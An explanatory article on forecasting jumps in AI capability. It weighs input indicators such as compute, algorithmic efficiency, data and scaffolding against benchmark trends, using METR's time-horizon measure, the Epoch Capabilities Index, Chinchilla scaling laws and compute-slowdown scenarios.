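# Inputs and benchmark streaks as evidence for forecasting jumps in AI capability

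## What are the two kinds of evidence?

To estimate what future AI systems will be able to do, and by when, forecasters use two kinds of evidence. One is change in the systems' inputs: computing power, training data, algorithms and the software that surrounds a model. The other is results on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models. Much of the time both point to steady improvement. Forecasting is harder when results start to improve faster than before, because the forecaster has to decide whether the new pace will last.

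In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, published a new measure of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and worked out the length of task that each AI model completes half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time. Growth in 2024 looked faster, closer to a doubling every four months.

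The choice of doubling time moved the forecast by about two years. Getting from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.6 doublings, so a model would get there around August 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or around September 2027 if each took four. The forecaster had six years of results supporting the seven-month figure and roughly one year supporting the four-month figure, and could also consider whether developers had changed how they built their models.

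### Four inputs

An input indicator is a measured change in something developers use to build or run AI systems, recorded before the resulting capability is measured. There are four main inputs.

Compute is the easiest input to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the training compute of leading systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than tenfold a year. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. It matters most for reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to work through a problem at length before answering.

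Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. They first measured how much extra compute improves capability within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe and differ only in scale. They then attributed any frontier improvement that compute could not explain to better recipes. This is a rough estimate based on three families of four models each, and the plausible range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

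Data is harder to isolate, partly because a training recipe includes the data, so the sixfold figure includes some gains from better data. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. The small model then does better than its own training compute would suggest, because it also benefits from some of the stronger model's compute through the data. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

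Forecasters often combine these three inputs into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If training compute grew fourfold in a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow 24-fold. Across the full range for efficiency, it could grow anywhere from fourfold to 200-fold, so a forecast based on effective compute can be much less certain than the training compute figures it uses.

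Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. METR discovered its effect by accident when it moved its tests to a new software platform. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 managed tasks of 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 minutes on the new one, using the same set of tasks. The margins of error for the two figures overlap heavily, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 and GPT-4o did better on the old platform. The difference for o3 is about a quarter of a doubling in task length, or a few weeks of progress at the pace of 2024.

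### When an indicator gives warning

Economists classify indicators by timing, and their terms also apply to AI capability. A leading indicator moves before the capability appears, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. Construction of a large data centre is a leading indicator of the models that developers will train there. A laboratory's own test of a newly trained model is a coincident indicator. Published benchmark scores usually lag, because companies choose when to announce them and mostly do so when they release a model. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's worry that a company could privately hold a far stronger model while its public scores crept upward. Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

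Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on what one is forecasting. Cotra would like to know what share of code changes inside AI companies are both written and reviewed by AI systems. That share lags the models that do the work, but it leads the next generation of models if the automated work speeds up research. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted under human direction, calls the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

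Training compute is used before a model is released, but an estimate of it published months after the release gives outsiders no warning.

### Trends, streaks and base rates

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models get good enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes three stages. At first a benchmark is too hard, and bad and terrible models both score near zero. Then scores separate the models. Finally the benchmark saturates, meaning that good and excellent models all score close to 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, but it can happen much sooner. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly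 saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Saturation matters to forecasters because it cuts short a series of benchmark results, and the evidence from results depends heavily on the length of the series. A trend is the line or curve that best fits a long series. A streak is a short run of recent results that all fall on the same side of the earlier trend. The seven-month doubling was a trend in 2025, and the faster results of 2024 were a streak.

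A streak deserves less weight than a trend with the same number of results, because chance produces streaks easily. Suppose nothing has changed and each new result is equally likely to land above or below the trend. The chance that the next four all land above it is 1 in 16. But people notice streaks after the fact, wherever they occur, and a series of 20 such results has a nearly even chance of containing at least one run of four above the trend. Real results are also less independent than coin tosses. Successive models share techniques, and evaluators often test them on the same tasks, so one quirk in the tasks can push several results in the same direction.

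However, a long trend is slow to show a real change of pace. In METR's 2026 revision, the doubling time for the whole period from 2019 was 196 days, the same as before, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster who looked only at the full series would have seen no acceleration. The 89-day figure comes from few models, though, and METR published no margin of error for it.

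A base rate helps a forecaster decide between the two readings. It is how often jumps of a given size have happened in comparable past series, where a jump is a result well above the earlier trend. If five of 50 comparable series had jumped in a typical year, the base rate would be 10% a year. The forecaster would use that as the starting estimate for a new jump, before considering the current streak or any news about inputs. The hard part is deciding which series are comparable.

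### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around saturation. The index turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so a series can continue after any single benchmark has worn out. The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

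expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score depends on the gap between C and D. It is 50% when the two are equal and climbs towards 100% as C rises above D.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

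| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Progress from 140 to 150 points adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A large gain on a steep benchmark can therefore come from ordinary progress, and a forecaster who follows only that benchmark may mistake it for a jump in capability.

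Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute figures. Any link between the index and compute is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores carry information. Because the scale has no natural unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

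The order of those two models reverses on software engineering benchmarks alone, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164, so a single overall score leaves out differences between domains. The index is probably least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new and difficult benchmark, so most of its scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), built largely on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

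### The time horizon

METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, 170 of them in the original study and 228 since January 2026. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model, inside a scaffold, six times on every task.

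The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which requires more reliability, was roughly one-fifth as long in the original study.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

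The curve may be too simple. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report a problem that bears directly on the puzzle of early 2025. When they let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take whatever shape fitted the data, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

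GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's newer tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Much of that rise lay in the easy stretch of the scale, so part of the apparent acceleration may have come from the tasks and not from the models. The tasks cannot explain the next gain in the same way, because there is no such stretch between an hour and the 320 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 reached nine months later. That gain implies a doubling time of under four months, or about six months at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.5, 170 minutes. These figures are least reliable for long tasks, because METR had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

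The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared an early version of the ECI with the logarithm of the time horizon and found that a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation. A steady yearly gain in index points therefore corresponds to a steady doubling time for the time horizon. If a forecaster plots the time horizon in hours on an ordinary scale, the curve will bend upward even when the doubling time has not changed.

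### A rise in level or a steeper slope

A jump can be a one-time gain or a lasting increase in pace, and the two have very different consequences. In the invented series below, a model index starts out gaining two points a quarter. In one version, a single advance adds five points in the fifth quarter, and then the old pace resumes. In the other, the pace doubles to four points a quarter from the fifth quarter on.

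| Quarter | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 130 |
| One-off rise in level | 106 | 113 | 115 | 117 | 119 | 135 |
| Steeper slope | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 | 154 |

At first the one-off rise looks larger than the effect of the steeper slope. By the sixth quarter the two versions are one point apart, which is less than the error in most measurements, and both would count as a streak. The only way to tell them apart is to track the gap from the old trend, which stays at five points after a one-off rise and keeps growing with a steeper slope. By the sixteenth quarter the one-off rise has brought the forecast forward by two and a half quarters, while the steeper slope has put the index 24 points above the old trend.

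In early 2025 the forecaster was around the sixth quarter. The right forecast was a doubling every seven months from a higher starting point if the gains of 2024 were a rise in level, or a doubling every four months if they were a change in slope. Ho and colleagues later fitted two straight lines to their capability scores and found the best break in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units. However, the same procedure often found accelerations in simulated data that had none. The fit also used data up to November 2025, so nobody could have made it in early 2025.

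Measurement error also affects level and slope differently. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, whereas the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length, however, would distort the doubling time. For example, if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this because METR has not released the necessary data.

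## Why would more inputs lead to more capability?

A forecaster who expects a jump because developers have bought more compute is relying on three steps. More inputs lower a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A lower loss goes with greater general ability, and greater ability produces higher scores on particular tasks. Researchers have measured the first step across many orders of magnitude and found it fairly regular. The link between loss and task scores is less regular, which is a problem because forecasts are about what models can do.

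### From inputs to loss

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over all tokens. The loss can't reach zero because the model would have to predict every token with certainty, and most sentences can continue in several ways.

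Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how the loss depends on size and data. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. One formula described the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can only make the model larger by training it on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla,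 which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an existing model four times its size. Chinchilla did better than the larger model on a wide range of tasks.

The constants they published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made things worse. The corrected version is:

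L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible with a larger model or more data. The table shows what happens when a developer increases Chinchilla's budget and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 0.157 |
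| 4× | 1.940 | 0.122 |
| 10× | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 24× | 1.906 | 0.089 |
| 100× | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Progress is steady if the budget keeps multiplying but slows if the budget grows by a fixed amount each year.

The formula is better at dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens than at predicting the loss of a much larger run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as long as the two exponents are about equal. Predicting the loss, however, requires all five constants to be right. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts larger runs poorly and that its errors grow with the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the run being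 predicted.

Small experiments can also hide the pattern. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, they saw no law. It appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. An irregular result in small models may therefore come from poor tuning. They warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

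### Effective compute

The formula treats the training recipe as fixed, but recipes improve. Effective compute, G × C, accounts for this by multiplying the compute the developer used (C) by the gain in efficiency since some reference date (G). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) built this gain into the loss formula. They assumed that each year of progress multiplies the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data by constant factors, and fitted those factors to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

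Starting from Chinchilla, the 24-fold growth in effective compute from the earlier example (four times the compute, six times the efficiency) lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.906, or about 3%. *Rosetta Stone* (Ho and colleagues) found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each Llama family, by 0.168 units per unit of ln C on average. Multiplying 0.168 by ln 24 gives a gain of 0.53 units, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gain is very roughly 14 points on the ECI scale. A model that started at 140 would go from 25% to about 86% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to about 67% on WeirdML.

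So a 3% change in loss can accompany a very large change in a score. The example combines formulas from different sets of models, so the final percentages are only illustrative. It also does not test the sixfold figure. The predicted gain of 0.53 units is close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier because the sixfold figure comes from the same measurements.

Using a single multiplier G assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations individually saved less than half the compute. The innovations also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold saving rather than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

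The big exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied if the compute needed halves every eight months. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gain they found came from two changes whose value depends on scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data.

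If that is right, G and C are not separate inputs. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas each year comes from two old ideas that help more as budgets rise, and it would shrink if budgets stopped rising. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 budgets were more than 10,000 times larger than those in the experiments. The experiments also left out improvements in data.

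Estimates of the current rate of gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher number by tracking how quickly the cheapest model at a given level of capability gets cheaper. This is a good measure of how fast followers can catch up, but a weaker guide to progress at the frontier, because followers can use distillation.

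### Data, reinforcement learning, inference and scaffolding

More data raises D in the loss formula, while better data changes the constants in ways no public formula describes. Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the recent efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's recipe about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are not very different, and developers have meanwhile spent billions on filtering text, generating synthetic text and building training tasks. Distillation is a case where data has a large effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

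Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved, R, as an S-curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. If R₀ is 20%, A is 80% and B is 1, the pass rate is 50% at C_mid, 60% at twice that compute and 68% at four times. Two methods with different ceilings can have similar pass rates early on, so early results are weak evidence of where a run will end.

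*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the ceiling usually appears only at budgets far beyond those of most researchers, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well as the S-curve. Extrapolation up to twice the compute, a short range for a forecaster, was highly reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. The tests behind the S-curve also used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they do not measure how far the skill carries over to other work.

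Inference compute and scaffolding don't change the training loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain to compare such improvements with extra training. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 60% with a new technique. If the same kind of model would need compute C′ to score 60% without it, the gain is C′/C.

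Most of these estimates are lower bounds because they come from published results. For example, Meta researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

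| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many benchmarks | 10× |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | over 10× on a coding benchmark | about 80× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 200× |
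| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | unchanged |

The fine-tuning these techniques required typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A large gain may therefore barely increase training compute, which makes it hard for a forecaster to anticipate. The unit can also mislead, as the last row shows, because a gain on one benchmark may not improve performance on another, whereas extra pre-training tends to help everywhere. All these figures come from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into the models themselves, so a forecaster cannot simply apply the old gains to a current model.

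Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same idea to that change. It fitted a curve from pre-training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. Yet the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

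A comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggested that the reasoning training and the longer answers contributed about equally, with each multiplying the gain roughly threefold. Each answer took 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The effect was large on competition mathematics but close to zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks, so a forecaster who knew about the new method in advance would still have had to guess where it would help.

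### The GPT-4 prediction

The best-known success in forecasting from inputs appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes two predictions the company made before GPT-4 had finished training. To predict the loss, its researchers fitted a curve to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extended it to GPT-4. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, and it was highly accurate when they measured GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

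The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers did not extrapolate the pass rate itself. They took its logarithm for each problem, averaged over problems, and found that the result approached zero along a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

If the left side falls from 2 to 1, the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered a forecast for each. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which is the published example, was very close, and four of the other five were almost as close. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

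OpenAI's method for predicting GPT-4's pass rate left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solved them too rarely to give a pass rate that could be extrapolated. A jump in capability would be most interesting on those problems. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, smaller models had been getting worse with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's researchers also knew how much compute GPT-4 used and could train the small models with the same methods. The report disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

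### From loss to task scores

Other researchers have found task scores harder to predict. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well, and called such abilities emergent. If emergence is common, a forecaster cannot predict a large model's task score from those of small models, because the small models' scores show no trend to extrapolate.

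Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the metric. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily, and errors are independent, the scores look like this:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

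The top row shows steady improvement, while the bottom row shows almost none and then a leap. OpenAI relies on this difference when it uses the logarithm of the pass rate. A forecaster is therefore better off tracking the smoother measure and converting it to the other at the end. But the leap is still real to anyone who needs the whole answer, and a small error in the top row becomes a large one in the bottom row.

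A better metric does not always help. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some breakthroughs stayed abrupt under every metric tried. On multiple-choice tests, a model can also give the right option a higher probability than before and still choose wrongly, because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more.

Observational scaling laws avoid the gap by not using loss. They use the published scores of existing models to estimate a few underlying abilities, then relate those abilities to compute and to performance on harder tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to about 100 public models and found that several apparently emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves. The method requires no new training, but the link to compute can differ a lot between model families. In the *Rosetta Stone* data,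 the slopes estimated by Ho and colleagues imply that ten times the compute raised ability by 0.46 units for Llama 2 and only 0.28 for Llama 3.1. The relation looks steadier when measured in METR's time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that a single slope fitted the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families well.

Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict breakthroughs on a task by fine-tuning small models on it. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a lower level of general ability, so their scores reveal a trend where ordinary small models score at chance. This allowed the researchers to predict emergence in models with up to four times as much training compute. That covers about one year of growth at fourfold a year, which is useful to a developer planning the next model.

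The relation between loss and task scores is often too irregular to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how the score changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped abruptly, were too noisy to read or showed no trend.

They then compared their results on ten of the tasks with those of a second study that had used some of the same training data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, possibly because of details such as the number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which training data looked better.

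The 39% is not the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will work. Some of the irregularity came from studying models too close together in ability. The BoolQ reading test, for instance, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. An index such as the ECI also averages over many benchmarks, so irregularities in single tasks should partly cancel. But a forecaster with only one benchmark should not assume that it is among the 39% that scale regularly.

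The link from loss to capability seems sound when models share the same pre-training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But frontier developers change their data with nearly every generation, often to improve particular skills, and then add reinforcement learning. Forecasts from compute are therefore most trustworthy when a developer scales up a known training recipe. When the recipe changes, compute still suggests the direction of progress, but the size of the gain on a given task is much harder to predict.

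### How long the effect takes

Even when every step works, the result comes later than the spending, because a developer has to obtain the chips, run experiments, and train, adapt and test the model. Whitfill and colleagues leave this delay out of their forecasting model for simplicity. They estimate that when the growth of experimental compute changes, the pace of algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new level within months. No public dataset measures the whole interval from purchase to benchmark score.

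GPT-4 is a partial example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, so its capability existed for about seven months before the public saw a score. The delay is much shorter for inference compute and scaffolding, because a developer can add either to an existing model and test the result the same week.

New algorithms can take the longest to raise capability, because an algorithm whose value grows with scale may look ordinary until someone pays for a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer was worth about 8 times the compute at the modest loss reached in their small experiments, and 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017.

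Benchmarks also add a delay. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method needed two to three months of new results to detect it, even when the speedup applied to every model and the noise was moderate. The method's false-alarm rate was 38%. With a release delay like GPT-4's, a forecaster who waited for scores to confirm a change in inputs would get that confirmation nine or ten months after the first faster-improving model finished training.

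## When do inputs and trends give different forecasts?

For most of the past decade, forecasting from compute and extending the benchmark trend would have given nearly the same result, because compute grew at a fairly constant rate. The forecasts differ when an input's growth rate changes, or when current systems score so close to zero on a task that there is no trend to extend.

### Why past data barely separate them

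Suppose a model's time horizon H is a power of compute C, and compute grows exponentially at rate g:

H = kC^γ

C = C₀e^(gt)

Substituting for C gives:

ln H = constant + γgt

The logarithm of the horizon is then a straight line in time, with slope γg. One forecaster fits that line to release dates and ignores compute. Another fits horizons to compute, estimates γ, multiplies it by compute's growth rate, g, and gets the same slope. Putting dates and compute into one regression does little to separate their effects, because the two rise together. Attributing all the progress to compute, all of it to the passage of time, or any mixture would fit the data almost equally well.

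*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such a power law. If a task takes n independent steps and a model fails each one with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The model's horizon is the n at which this probability is 50%, or about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their steps are not independent, but the example shows how a steady fall in errors can keep doubling the horizon.

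Now suppose that γ is 1, so that the horizon is proportional to compute. While compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6 months. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the doubling time becomes 12 months, but the trend fitted to earlier results still gives 6. Starting from a horizon of one hour, the forecasts are:

| Years after the slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
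| Trend in time | 2 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Based on compute | 1.4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.7 years on the old trend and 7.4 years with slower compute growth.

The difference would take a while to show in benchmark results. According to METR's note on the limits of its measure, the margin of error for one model's horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction. The two forecasts differ by only a factor of two after a year. With a milder slowdown, in which compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the doubling time would rise from 6 months to 7.6, and the forecasts would take almost two and a half years to differ by that much. A forecaster who tracks compute directly could know about the slowdown long before then.

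### A compute slowdown at OpenAI

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated what a slowdown at OpenAI would do to time horizons. Their model adds something the simple example leaves out, which is that algorithms also improve. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, a slowdown in training compute would matter less. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they would not. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and ideas get harder to find over time. The pace of algorithmic progress then settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth of experimental compute:

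growth of H = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

If both kinds of compute grow at the rate g, the horizon grows at γ(1 + r)g, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate. They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon grows at 0.89 times the rate of compute, so the simple example with γ = 1 is a close approximation. This is consistent with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate.

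Whitfill and colleagues built the compute series from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. It covers training and experiments but not the compute used to serve customers. To convert dollars into operations, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and how heavily it used them. For future years, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by *The Information*. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

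If the trend continues, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they reach it in 2033, and the delay at 80% reliability is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by only about two years, because models make more of the necessary progress before growth slows. The choice of method therefore matters most for the hardest milestones.

The evidence for γ comes from 30 data points on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons. Correcting for how each developer split its compute between model size and data raised this to 95%. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curve that bends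 to match them fits slightly better. Using that curve lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

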